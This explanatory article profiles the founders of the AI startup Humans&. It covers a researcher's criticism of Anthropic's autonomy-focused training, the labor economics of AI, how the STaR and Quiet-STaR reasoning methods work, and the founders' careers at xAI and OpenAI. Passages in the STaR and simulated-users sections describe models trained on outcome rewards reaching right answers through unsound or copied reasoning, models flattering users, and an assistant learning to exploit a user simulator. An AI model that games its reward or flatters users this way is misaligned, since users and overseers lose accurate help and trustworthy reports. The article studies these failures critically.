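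A better counterexample to Peng is learning mode, which Anthropic introduced for students in April 2025 and later brought to Claude Code. It uses questions to lead students towards an answer. In Claude Code, it stops at intervals and leaves a marked gap in the code for the programmer to fill. A lab that cared only about autonomy would have no reason to build this. Still, users have to switch it on, and Anthropic never advertised a model by how much its users had learned.

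### Whether unattended work replaces people

Peng's objection assumes that training a model to work alone leads to making people unnecessary. The way the training works is a good argument for that assumption. Long-horizon reinforcement learning usually rewards only the finished work, and the training environment often has no person to consult. A model trained this way gets no reward for asking a good question halfway through, or for leaving its user better able to do the next task. If engineers repeat this with longer and longer tasks, they should expect a model that is good at working without people.

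Some economists worry about the same thing on a larger scale. MIT's Sloan business school warns in its account of a panel discussion that automation is the default unless someone intervenes. The MIT researchers Zana Buçinca and Daron Acemoglu recommend AI systems that specialize in one field, follow the way its experts work and explain themselves so that workers improve. A general model that works alone for 30 hours and delivers a finished product is nearly the opposite.

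On the other hand, people still decide what is worth doing before a 30-hour run and judge the result afterward. If a shopkeeper who could never have paid a programmer gets a working stock system overnight, nobody has lost a job. Ben Shneiderman, the computer scientist whom the Times quoted in support of human-centered AI, has long argued that automation and human control are separate dimensions and that a good design can have high levels of both. A modern camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still decides what to photograph. On this view, a lab can train models for autonomy and leave it to product designers to build in human control.

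Autor (2024), a labor economist at MIT, offers a more hopeful version. He argues that computers concentrated decisions in the hands of highly educated experts and automated many middle-skill office and factory jobs, and that AI could reverse this by letting more workers do expert tasks. But that requires a tool that supports the judgment of a worker such as a nurse, and an agent that makes the decision itself doesn't obviously do that. Autor's argument therefore only partly supports the kind of training that Peng disliked.

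Even a tool that plainly augments each worker can reduce the number of workers. Suppose ten people write 100 reports a month, and AI doubles what each can write. If customers still want 100 reports, five people are enough. If the lower price makes them want 250, the firm needs twelve or thirteen. In a simple model where prices fall in line with costs, employment changes in proportion to

a^(e − 1)

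where a is the factor by which output per worker has grown and e is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. Employment grows if e is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The formula has no term for whether the AI worked alone or in conversation with someone, which is a problem for Peng's contrast and for the Economic Index as well. Acemoglu, Autor and their colleague Simon Johnson draw a related conclusion. Of the five types of technology they distinguish, MIT Sloan reports, only the type that creates new tasks for people is unambiguously good for workers.

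The most detailed evidence comes from a study by Anthropic's own staff, published nine months after Peng's interview. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Anthropic was producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson, and individual employees' output rose as they took up new tools. These gains look like complementarity, but junior posts also fell as a share of the company's technical hiring, and hiring managers were asking more for judgment and autonomy and less for technical knowledge. The number of junior posts may not have fallen, since the company was growing, but their smaller share is not encouraging for people looking for a first job.

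The study also found that human attention had become the scarce resource. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person, and that the median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year before. In the blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, software engineer Hochstein (2026) recognizes an old finding from research on safety-critical systems, that automation gave people different work, some of it entirely new, rather than less work. Hochstein also notes that Wilmers and colleagues never ask whether keeping the agents busy is important to the business.

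A lab that learns its agents are mostly waiting for people can either train them to use people's attention better, by asking fewer and better questions and showing their work in a form people can check, or train them to need less of it. In these terms, Peng's complaint is that Anthropic preferred the second approach, and the 2025 launch announcements support her claim.

Evidence from workers elsewhere doesn't fully support either side. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies reported few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles around the model. Because these companies chose to buy Claude and agreed to talk to its maker, the sample is skewed in Claude's favor, and the reduced hiring deserves more weight than the favorable findings. Together with the study of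 Anthropic's staff, the interviews suggest that AI has so far complemented many people who already had jobs and substituted for some who would otherwise have been hired.

Peng's inference is therefore too strong if it means that autonomous models must replace people. It works better as a claim about priorities. If a lab rewards its models for finishing tasks alone, they will get better at that, and whether people benefit will depend on choices that other companies make later. Peng objected to the absence of people from long tasks, not to the tasks themselves, since the founders' plans for Humans& also depended on them.

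### A resignation over catastrophic risk

Another researcher left Anthropic for a very different reason. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab* that this researcher quit in September 2026, warning that the company was acting irresponsibly and threatening the survival of humankind.

The two objections would need different remedies. If Anthropic could prove that Claude would always stay under human control, that would answer the second researcher's objection but not Peng's, since a perfectly safe model can still do a junior programmer's job. A model that worked very well with people might still be dangerous if it became powerful enough. The objections overlap because a model that works unattended for 30 hours may also go unchecked for that long, but Peng didn't make this argument in what she told the Times.

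### The exit from Humans&

On 30 July 2026, Peng announced on X that her last day at Humans& had been 29 July. She left before the company released its products that autumn. Neither Peng nor Humans& has publicly given a reason for her departure, and her next job is not public.

Her exit has no clear bearing on what she said in January. Founders leave companies for many reasons unrelated to the company's philosophy, so she may still hold that view of people and machines. But Humans& lost its only public critic of a former employer before anyone outside could see whether its models would treat people differently from Anthropic's.

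## The reasoning research that three founders did together

Three of the five founders of Humans&, Eric Zelikman, Noah Goodman and Georges Harik, did research together before they started the company. *STaR* (2022), by Zelikman, Yuhuai Wu, Jesse Mu and Goodman, showed that a language model could get better at reasoning by training on reasoning steps it had written itself. *Quiet-STaR* (2024), which Zelikman and Goodman wrote with Harik, Yijia Shao, Varuna Jayasiri and Nick Haber, extended the idea from questions with known answers to ordinary text. The models in both papers are small and weak by current standards, and their scores are out of date.

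Goodman and Haber were Zelikman's doctoral advisers at Stanford. Goodman co-wrote six of the 19 selected works on Zelikman's website, and Harik co-wrote one. Harik and Jayasiri were both at the company Notbad AI at the time. In a March 2024 post on X, Goodman called Quiet-STaR "the culmination of years of thinking about thinking". Andi Peng and Yuchen He did not co-write either paper.

Wu, who shares first authorship of STaR with Zelikman, later co-founded xAI. Zelikman joined xAI in March 2024, the month Quiet-STaR came out, and his connection to Wu may have helped bring him there. Zelikman, Goodman and Harik may have started a company together because they already knew how to work with one another from their joint papers, which is a simpler reason than a shared objection to the large labs.

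### How STaR works

By 2022, researchers knew that large language models often give better answers if they write out their steps first. In *Learning to Reason, Insights from Language Modeling*, a talk at MIT, Goodman (2024) described an experiment on why this happens. His student Ben Prystawski invented a world of 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another, and trained a small model on descriptions of it. Writing out intermediate steps didn't help if each description covered the whole world, but if each covered only a few neighboring variables, the model estimated the link between two distant variables with less bias when it could write down other variables first. People also learn about the world in small pieces, and Goodman suggests that reasoning joins the pieces together.

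There were two common ways to make a model write such steps. People could write thousands of rationales for it to train on, which was expensive. Or researchers could put a few examples in the prompt, which was cheap but usually less accurate than training the model to give the answer directly. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs only a few written examples and a large set of questions with known answers. It runs as a loop:

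1. The researchers place about ten worked examples in front of each training question. The model imitates them and writes a rationale and an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the known one and keeps the rationale only if the answer is right.
3. Where the model failed, the program asks again with the correct answer marked as a hint. If the model now reaches that answer, the program keeps the new rationale but deletes the hint, as if the model had needed no help. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization.
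4. The researchers fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on all the rationales they have kept.
5. The improved model attempts the questions again, and the loop repeats until its scores level off.

Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model, because repeatedly training the same copy could make it memorize its examples. Without the hints, the loop would stall, because the model would train only on questions it could already answer and learn nothing from the rest.

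To see how this works over two rounds, suppose the training set has four sums and the model can add digits but never carries.

| Sum | Round 1, no hint | Round 1, with hint | Round 2, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 3 | 7, kept | Not needed | 7, kept |
| 31 + 42 | 73, kept | Not needed | 73, kept |
| 27 + 48 | 65, discarded | 75, kept | 75, kept |
| 58 + 67 | 115, discarded | 115 again, discarded | 125, kept |

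In round 1 the model writes that 7 plus 8 is 15, puts down the 5, adds 2 and 4, and gets 65. Given the correct answer, 75, as a hint, it writes a new version that carries the 1. The hint doesn't help with 58 + 67, and hints also failed at times in the real experiments. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on three rationales, one of which shows how to carry. In round 2 the model carries without a hint and solves a sum it had failed twice.

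However, the program also kept a rationale for 31 + 42 that used a faulty method. The model still got the right answer because that sum requires no carrying.

### Why it approximates reinforcement learning

Seen as reinforcement learning, STaR gives the model a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its objective is the total score that the model can expect over all the training questions:

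J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the known answer to question i, ŷᵢ is the model's answer, and E is the average over all the rationales and answers the model might write. The term 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If the model's chances on the four sums are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, then J is 1.8 out of a possible 4. To raise J, training should change the model's internal numbers in this direction:

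∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ]

The last part is the change that makes the rationale r̂ᵢ and its answer more likely, given the question xᵢ. A wrong answer multiplies that change by zero, so fine-tuning only on the rationales that led to correct answers does nearly the same thing.

STaR only approximates the formula, for three reasons. It normally takes the model's single most likely attempt at each question, whereas the formula averages over many possible attempts. It trains the model several times on the same batch of attempts, although the model has changed since writing them. And when the model writes rationales with hints, it has already seen the answer. In principle, researchers should weight those rationales to correct for this, but Goodman said the correction made no difference when his group tried it.

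Unlike STaR, most reinforcement learning for today's models also makes failed attempts less likely. Still, *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) treats STaR as one of three main reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. But the essay *why we think* calls training on filtered rationales "a rudimentary form" of reinforcement learning.

### What STaR achieved

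Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Given only examples in the prompt, GPT-J got less than 1 percent of two-digit sums right. One round of STaR with hints raised this to 32 percent. After 16 rounds, accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5 percent, compared with 76.3 percent for a baseline trained on 10,000 sums without written steps. With hints, the model learned sums of several lengths at once, rather than mastering one length at a time as it did without them. After some training on longer sums, it also solved many with nine or ten digits, which it had never seen.

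The other two tests used ordinary language. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options per question. One question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the answer is a grocery cart. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model and method | Parameters | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
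|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, prompted for an answer | 6 billion | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-J, prompted for a rationale | 6 billion | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers | 6 billion | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-J, STaR without hints | 6 billion | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-J, STaR with hints | 6 billion | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| LaMDA, prompted for a rationale | 137 billion | 55.6 | Not tested |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers | 175 billion | 73.0 | Not tested |

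The impressive result is on CommonsenseQA, a test on which people get 89 percent. GPT-J trained with STaR came within half a point of GPT-3, a model about 30 times its size, which is a gap of roughly six questions out of 1,221. But GPT-3 had trained without rationales, so the comparison doesn't show what a large model could do with the same method. Zelikman and colleagues also reported the best result from each run, which may slightly overstate STaR's performance.

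On GSM8K, a benchmark that is now easy for leading models, STaR scored nearly twice as high as direct fine-tuning but still failed about nine problems in ten. Hints made little difference on this benchmark because they supplied only 0.5 percent of the training problems.

The researchers also asked 20 online participants to rank rationales for the same answers. Participants were 30 percent more likely to rank STaR's rationales above those of the untrained GPT-J, and 74 percent more likely to prefer them to rationales written by people. Zelikman and colleagues did not conclude from the second figure that GPT-J explained things as well as a person, because the human rationales came from paid workers who often had not tried very hard. In one version of that dataset, the explanation "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears more than 400 times.

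### Right answers from bad reasoning

STaR assumes that a rationale leading to a right answer is better than one leading to a wrong answer. That is true on average, but Zelikman and colleagues found many exceptions. One question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking if a squirrel has run up to its home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree. In other cases it restated the question instead of giving a reason. When the researchers included hints in the training examples, the model learned to copy the hinted answer regardless of its reasoning. In one case it argued for an airport and then chose a train station.

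The program keeps more bad reasoning when answers are easier to guess. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 20 questions out of 100 and guesses on the other 80. If the questions are all yes-or-no, it guesses about 40 of them right, and two-thirds of the rationales the program keeps come from lucky guesses. With five options, it guesses about 16 right, and the share is 44 percent. If the answer is a five-digit number, almost no guesses are right.

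The paper warned that yes-or-no questions would be a problem. Goodman later reported that when his group used plain STaR on logic questions with two possible answers, the model's output turned into gibberish. The model began to improve only after they added software that forced its formal steps to be logically valid. Using more random attempts instead of hints caused similar trouble in the original experiments. The model reached more right answers by luck, and its written steps for addition became meaningless.

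The method needs a fairly capable starting model, because one that gets nothing right produces nothing to train on. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on addition. STaR can also amplify prejudice in a dataset if prejudiced reasoning leads to the answers marked as correct. And a rationale may not show how the model chose its answer, since the model could choose first and then write a justification.

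Goodman was not very concerned about that last problem. He told the MIT audience that researchers should check whether people can understand the rationales if they are meant to explain, but that his group had treated them as internal steps in a calculation. This view differs from the later ambition of Humans& to build AI around people. STaR was also designed to avoid the need for human-written reasoning, which the group considered too expensive.

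Models trained with the same idea on a much larger scale had the same weakness. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models trained to reach right answers, such as the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, attempted difficult competition problems, and people graded their solutions. The models got 80.1 percent of the final answers right, but only 39.7 percent of the solutions had sound reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gave a small model up to 64 attempts at each problem from a mathematics competition. The model's score kept rising with more attempts when one right answer was enough to count a problem as solved, but it was much lower and seemed to level off when the reasoning also had to be valid.

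*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. It has a second model read the reasoning and try to predict the answer. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main baseline and describes a loss of calibration, meaning that a model's confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right. This is plausible because STaR trains a model only on its successful attempts, which gives it no training in when to be uncertain.

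One remedy is to check the reasoning as well. *PRIME* (2026) argues that training should reward a solution only if both its derivation and its answer are correct. Its benchmark for programs that judge solutions includes flawed derivations that happen to reach the right answer. Checking the reasoning helps if the judge is reliable, but judging a derivation is much harder than comparing two numbers.

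### Quiet-STaR

Quiet-STaR does not rely on collections of questions with known answers, which cover only a small part of what people reason about. Most writing leaves out some reasoning, such as steps in a proof or what one person in a conversation believes about the other. A model that can fill in this reasoning should be better at predicting the words that come next, so its reasoning can be judged by how well it predicts them instead of against an answer key.

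After every word or word fragment in a text, the model writes a short hidden rationale, 16 fragments long in one of the experiments. It then predicts the next words both with and without the rationale, and a small added network picks a weight, w, for combining the two:

final score = w × (score with the rationale) + (1 − w) × (score without it)

The program converts these scores into probabilities. The weight is useful early in training, when the rationales are still bad and relying on them would make the predictions worse.

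To decide which rationales are helpful, the program has the model write several at the same point in the text and compares them. The reward for each is

r = log p − log p̄

where p is the probability that the model gives to the next few words of the real text after writing that rationale, and p̄ is the average of p over all the rationales at that point. Suppose there are two, and they lead to probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The average is 0.25, so the helpful rationale earns about 0.47 and the unhelpful one about −0.92. Training makes the helpful one more likely. Zelikman and colleagues found that training was more stable if they ignored negative rewards, so the unhelpful one has no effect, just as a wrong answer has none in STaR.

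In one of their examples, the next part of a chemistry text describes how magnesium nitride forms. The model began writing the equation for the reaction in its hidden rationale, which helped it predict that the next words would be about heating the metal. For most words, a rationale makes no difference. The ending of "the person is run-", for example, is easy to predict without one.

The researchers used the method to train Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on web pages with a lot of mathematics. They then tested it on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K with no worked examples and no training on either test. Its score rose from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on CommonsenseQA and from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on GSM8K. Training on general web pages raised the scores less, to 42.6 and 8.1 percent. The 10.9 percent on GSM8K is close to STaR's score, but STaR had used an older model and trained it on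 GSM8K's practice problems.

Longer rationales gave better results. This suggests that their content was useful, though a longer rationale also lets the model do more computation. In an earlier study by other researchers, a model that only inserted a meaningless pause gained less than 2 points on CommonsenseQA and got worse on GSM8K.

Quiet-STaR also seemed to help when the model wrote out its reasoning. Mistral answered each of 128 GSM8K problems eight times, and its most common answer was scored. Its score rose from 40.6 to 47.7 percent with Quiet-STaR, but on such a small set that is a difference of only nine problems.

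The method needed a lot of computation for what it achieved. On a page of 1,000 word fragments, one 16-fragment rationale at each point adds up to 16,000 fragments of hidden text, and the method needs several rationales at each point. The average prediction hardly improved, because the method mainly helped with the few words that were hard to guess. In several runs, the test scores eventually fell again. The researchers also tried the method on only one model, which had already finished pretraining.

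Other researchers have since returned to the idea of rewarding reasoning during pretraining. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons before predicting the next word fragment, and gets a reward only if the prediction is right. *RLP* (2025) is closer to Quiet-STaR and rewards a rationale for making the real text more probable. It compares that probability with the probability predicted without a rationale, while Quiet-STaR compares rationales with one another.

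### Whether STaR led to the industry's reasoning models

On his website, Zelikman writes that no paper before STaR had trained language models to reason "in natural language using their own rationales". The STaR paper cites earlier work that met one of those two conditions. One team had trained models on explanations written by people, and another had repeatedly trained a model on its own successful proofs, but in a formal language that a computer could check. STaR's loop also drew on Expert Iteration, a 2017 technique in which a program improves at a game by imitating a slower and stronger player. Zelikman's claim seems fair with both conditions included, and it is narrower than a claim to have invented reasoning models.

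The dates also support him. OpenAI released o1, which started the industry's rush into reasoning models, on 12 September 2024, about two years after STaR and six months after Quiet-STaR. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, gives the model's internal name as Strawberry. Two months earlier, Reuters had reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) that, according to an unnamed source, Strawberry had similarities to STaR.

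This is weak evidence that OpenAI took the idea from Stanford. The source spoke of similarities, and OpenAI could have reached the same method from the older work that STaR built on. Goodman told Reuters that STaR could in theory take language models beyond human intelligence, which was "both exciting and terrifying", but he had no connection with OpenAI and didn't know how Strawberry worked. Joshua Tenenbaum, who introduced Goodman's talk at MIT that October, said there was good reason to think that OpenAI had scaled up closely related ideas, though nobody quite knew.

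STaR left much to invent, and Goodman called it the simplest imaginable reinforcement learning of its kind. He also pointed out that o1 often noticed a mistake, went back and tried something else, which earlier models rarely did. He thought earlier models had few examples of this to learn from because people publish their solutions and not their false starts. His group tested this with a game in which players combine a few numbers to reach a target. A small model trained on complete searches, including wrong turns, solved far more new games than one trained only on perfect solutions. Further training with either STaR or a more elaborate algorithm helped a little more before the gains levelled off. Goodman guessed that models would need to explore more boldly to improve further.

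Researchers have since extended the loop in several ways. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists descendants including V-STaR, which also learns from wrong solutions by training a second model to judge them, and STaR-GATE, which rewards a model for asking useful questions. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes using the same approach to teach a model how to search for a solution. Many reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 learn through GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and training favors the answers that did better than the rest of the group, so the model also learns from failed attempts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places STaR among the steps that led to such training. That placement is reasonable whether or not anyone at OpenAI was following STaR.

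### Why conversation rarely has a checkable answer

All these methods need something to compare the model's output with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* observes that reinforcement learning for reasoning works best when the reward can be checked. Mathematics suits it because a program can compare the final number with the known answer, though the program may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. When someone at MIT asked Goodman what to do without known answers, he suggested comparing the output with a long reference response that researchers trust, even if it contains no single answer, or treating the model's most common answer as correct. He said the second approach gave some improvement, but less than real answers did.

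Suppose a woman tells a colleague that she is thinking of quitting her job. Several replies could be good, and the best one depends on things she may not have mentioned, such as her savings or a quarrel with her manager. It may take a year to learn whether the advice was sound, and by then much else in her life will have changed. Nobody could write an answer key for a program to check the reply against. The model's most common reply can't serve as the key either, because it shows only what the model tends to say.

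She could rate the reply herself, but people often rate flattery highly. A thumbs-up also resembles the yes-or-no questions on which STaR failed. If she gives most polite replies a thumbs-up, the program will keep many that didn't help her.

Quiet-STaR seems to solve part of this problem, because a transcript of a conversation always contains the next words to predict. Training on transcripts this way might teach a model a lot about how people talk and what they leave unsaid. But it would not teach the model which reply would have helped, because the model is rewarded for predicting a colleague's advice even when that advice was bad.

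A program can check the results of some conversations, such as whether a group found a meeting time that everyone could make. It can't check most of the help people want from a colleague, so the founders of Humans& could not simply apply their old method to their new subject. They needed another source of reward, or a way to train without a single right answer.

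## Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He leave xAI

Eric Zelikman was a Stanford doctoral student when he joined xAI in March 2024, and he describes himself on his website as on leave from the degree. He left xAI in September 2025. He dates his job at Humans& from the same month, so he probably had the new company in mind before he left xAI.

Much of his research at Stanford was about getting models to do more by themselves. Besides STaR and its successor, he wrote *Self-Taught Optimizer* with Eliana Lorch, Lester Mackey and Adam Kalai. They gave GPT-4 a program for improving other programs and had GPT-4 improve that program. Someone who knew only his publications would have expected him to be happy at a frontier AI lab.

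### His work on Grok

xAI released Grok 2 in August 2024, five months after Zelikman arrived. His website supports the company's account of his part in it, which Chowdhry reported, over the one from Scale Venture Partners. It mentions pretraining data and not post-training. The company's announcement uses almost the same words as the website, so the two are really one source. But a person who had led post-training would have little reason to leave it off his own website and mention a more modest job in its place.

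The work of Keiran Paster, a colleague at xAI, better illustrates what pretraining data work involves. For Grok 3, Paster filtered web pages and chose how much of each kind of text to include. He also ran ablations, trials in which researchers remove or change one ingredient and measure the effect.

The sources agree about the later models. For Grok 3, released in February 2025, Zelikman says he started and scaled up the reinforcement learning (RL) that taught the model to reason. Paster was also on the reasoning team from its early days. For Grok 4, released that July, Zelikman built the infrastructure and the recipe for training agents. He also led several experimental projects that xAI had not released when he wrote his biography, and he doesn't describe them.

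### Ten times as much reinforcement learning

xAI said it had used ten times as much computing power on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, picked this out as the most striking number in the launch, and took it as further evidence that labs were getting more of their improvements from post-training. Paster puts the increase at "over 10x". xAI also said that it ran the training on a cluster of 200,000 graphics cards, and that it had extended its checkable training questions from mathematics and coding to many other subjects.

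Most of the work in this kind of training is writing attempts, and its size is roughly

questions × attempts per question × length of each attempt

If a lab has 10,000 questions and the model tries each one 16 times, averaging 5,000 word fragments per attempt, it writes 800 million fragments. With twice as many questions and attempts five times as long, it writes 8 billion. xAI's tenfold increase could have come from any such mix of changes, or from going through the questions more often. The increase is also hard to judge without knowing the starting amount, since ten times a small amount may still be small. xAI's claim that it ran the RL for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining is more informative, because labs had usually used far more compute for pretraining than for RL.

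Training is harder to run with agents because they search the web, execute code and wait for results, so some attempts take much longer than others. If 64 attempts run at once on 64 graphics cards, and 63 finish in two minutes while the last takes 20, a training program that waits for the slowest gets 146 minutes of work from 1,280 minutes of card time, or about 11 percent. Engineers can train on the finished attempts while the others continue, but then the model changes while some attempts are still running, and training can become unstable if the old and new versions differ too much. The infrastructure is the software that handles all this, and the recipe is the choice of tasks, scores and settings.

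This kind of training makes a model better at finishing a task without help. Andi Peng objected to it at Anthropic, and Zelikman had helped build it at xAI. Within weeks of leaving xAI, he was arguing publicly that labs relied on it too heavily.

### The argument on No Priors

Zelikman made the argument in an interview with the investor Sarah Guo on the technology podcast No Priors on 9 October 2025. The podcast site Castbox has a machine-written summary that is good enough for following his reasoning but not accurate enough to quote him from, since it calls him "Eric Selkman" and his company "Human's End".

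Zelikman believed that much of humanity's talent goes unused. At first he thought the answer was automation, because people would be free to pursue what they cared about once machines took over their work. He later came to think that the machines would first have to identify what people cared about, and he found this harder than he had expected.

He then said current models are bad at it because labs train them on tasks and treat each conversation as a single turn, so the training doesn't account for what happens to the person afterward. According to the summary, he blamed this for models' flattery and their failure to earn people's trust. He thought models were strong in areas such as arithmetic, where answers are easy to check, and much weaker at understanding emotions and values. Even in coding, he saw limits in how much text a model can take in at once and in what its training data covers.

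The standard way to score a series of events in RL shows why the single turn matters:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃

Here r₀ is the user's rating of today's reply, r₁ to r₃ are the ratings of the next three conversations, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the later ratings count. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. If the model praises it, the user rates the reply 0.9 today but rates each later conversation only 0.4, after the plan has gone badly. If the model criticizes it candidly, the ratings are 0.6 today and 0.8 in each later conversation. When γ is 0, only today's rating counts, so praise has the higher total. Criticism has the higher total once γ is above about 0.45, and when γ is 1 the totals are 3.0 for criticism and 2.1 for praise.

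The formula is old and any lab could use it, but the later ratings are hard to get. Zelikman compared the problem to studying a slowly progressing disease, where researchers may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked. He also said that the industry had invested too little in memory. Without memory, a model can't connect a failure with advice it gave a month earlier. Labs hadn't ignored memory altogether. OpenAI had let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations since April 2025, but recalling facts about a user is easier than learning from what happened to them.

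Zelikman disagreed with the industry's habit of removing people to save time. He argued that people and models could achieve more together because people catch errors and have ideas of their own. If a job takes 20 decisions and a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it will get all 20 right in only 36 percent of cases. A person who corrects four out of five mistakes as they happen would raise that to 82 percent.

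That advantage shrinks as models improve. At 99.9 percent accuracy per decision, the model working alone finishes without a mistake 98 percent of the time, compared with 99.6 percent with the same person watching. Few employers would pay for that difference unless mistakes were very expensive, so error correction is a reason to keep people in the work for now. The claim about goals should hold for longer, because however accurate a model becomes, it still has to find out what the person wants, and that can change during the work.

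Research on understanding people would be just as useful for automating office work as for augmenting the people who do it. Zelikman looked forward to models that remember a user's plans and upcoming events, so the user no longer has to keep supplying background. Such a model would be pleasant to work with. It would also be much easier to hand a whole job to, just as a manager delegates more to an assistant who needs little briefing.

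### Simulated users

Zelikman had already worked on one way around the shortage of data, which is to have a language model simulate the person. Scale Venture Partners writes that his early work on training models as "user simulators" directly informs how Humans& approaches long conversations. The closest match in his list of publications is *Generating and Evaluating Tests for K-12 Students with Language Model Simulations*, a 2023 paper he wrote with Wanjing Anya Ma and colleagues. In it, language models simulated schoolchildren taking a reading test.

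In this test, children silently read short sentences and mark each one true or false as quickly as they can. Schools need several equally difficult versions to follow a child's progress through the year, and test makers normally try every new sentence on hundreds of children to measure its difficulty. The researchers had GPT-4 write new sentences according to experts' rules, then fine-tuned another language model on real children's answers to predict how those children would respond to unseen sentences. They used these predictions to estimate each sentence's difficulty and ambiguity, dropped the unsuitable ones and assembled a new test.

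When 234 children in grades 2 to 8 took the new test, their scores correlated at 0.93 with their scores on a standard version written by experts, which means one score accounts for about 86 percent of the variation in the other. The result is impressive, but marking sentences true or false is very different from talking to an assistant about one's life.

To apply the method to conversation, one model might play a user with a goal it doesn't fully state at the start, such as changing careers without moving to another city. The assistant would talk with it over many turns, and a program would then score the outcome. Simulating a year of conversations can take minutes, so the assistant can learn from thousands of simulated years.

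The assistant could learn to please the simulator. If simulated users forgive mistakes more readily than real people, or enjoy flattery more, training will reward the assistant for exploiting that. The reading researchers could check their simulator by giving the finished test to real children. Properly checking a simulated year of advice would require following real users for a year, so researchers would again face a long wait for results.

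### Whether the argument was about xAI

In the published account of the interview, Zelikman criticizes the whole industry without singling out any company, and Guo's notes for the episode present his criticism the same way. In the short biography on his website, Zelikman says he believes in models that "understand and empower people, instead of replacing or automating them away", and he lists his work at xAI as achievements. Peng, by contrast, named Anthropic and said what she disliked about its models.

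xAI still falls within the criticism, and in 2025 it offered two good examples. In August, a month before Zelikman left, Musk announced Macrohard, a project to build a software company staffed entirely by AI. It is hard to imagine a purer case of removing people. xAI had also launched "companions" that summer, animated characters for users to talk to. These do try to connect with people's emotions, but a company can make a companion more engaging without making it any better for the user. According to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, the companions didn't attract as much engagement as Musk wanted. Zelikman does not appear to have commented publicly on either project, so his views on them are a guess.

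Zelikman's argument was also partly a criticism of his own work. STaR rewards a model for reaching a known answer, and the agent training for Grok 4 rewarded the model for completing tasks. A researcher who has spent four years on a method is well placed to see what it leaves out, and Zelikman may have left more to try a new research direction than to protest.

In the interview, Zelikman explains what he wanted to build more clearly than why he had to leave xAI to build it. He may have proposed the idea at xAI and met with no interest, or he may have wanted his own company from the start. The usual account of the founders fits him only loosely. He did object to AI that replaces people, but he was criticizing the entire industry while recruiting for a new company, and the last minutes of the interview are about whom he hoped to hire.

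### Yuchen He's route through OpenAI

Yuchen He has said much less in public. eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* describes him as a former xAI researcher who worked on Grok. Other coverage in January 2026 called him a former OpenAI researcher. The two descriptions are compatible, because OpenAI's records show someone of that name worked there before Humans& existed.

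OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) credits the people who built the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It lists Yuchen He twice, among 18 people who worked on deployment, alignment and post-training, and among 12 who did research on safety systems. In 2024, OpenAI also listed him as a contributor to o1, its first reasoning model.

These lists don't say when people worked at OpenAI, and they often include people who have already left. The GPT-4V credits name Kyle Kosic, who had joined xAI by the time they came out. The o1 list names OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had left four months before the model's release. So Yuchen He may also have left OpenAI some time before o1 appeared. But Musk founded xAI only in 2023, and the o1 credit places Yuchen He's OpenAI work later than the GPT-4V project. Yuchen He therefore most likely went from OpenAI to xAI and then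 to Humans&, and probably spent less than two years at xAI. A more complicated order is possible, since Kosic went from OpenAI to xAI and back, but nothing suggests that Yuchen He did the same.

His time at OpenAI is a simpler explanation for why Reuters counted OpenAI among the founders' former employers, though Reuters may also have meant the wider founding team. It also means that one Humans& founder wrote STaR and another worked on the OpenAI model that, according to Reuters' unnamed source, had similarities to it.

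Yuchen He has not publicly said why he left OpenAI or xAI, and the date he left xAI is not public. Articles that say the five founders left in protest give him a motive he has never stated. He may share Zelikman's views, since he joined Humans&, but he may also have joined for the work, the colleagues or the shares.

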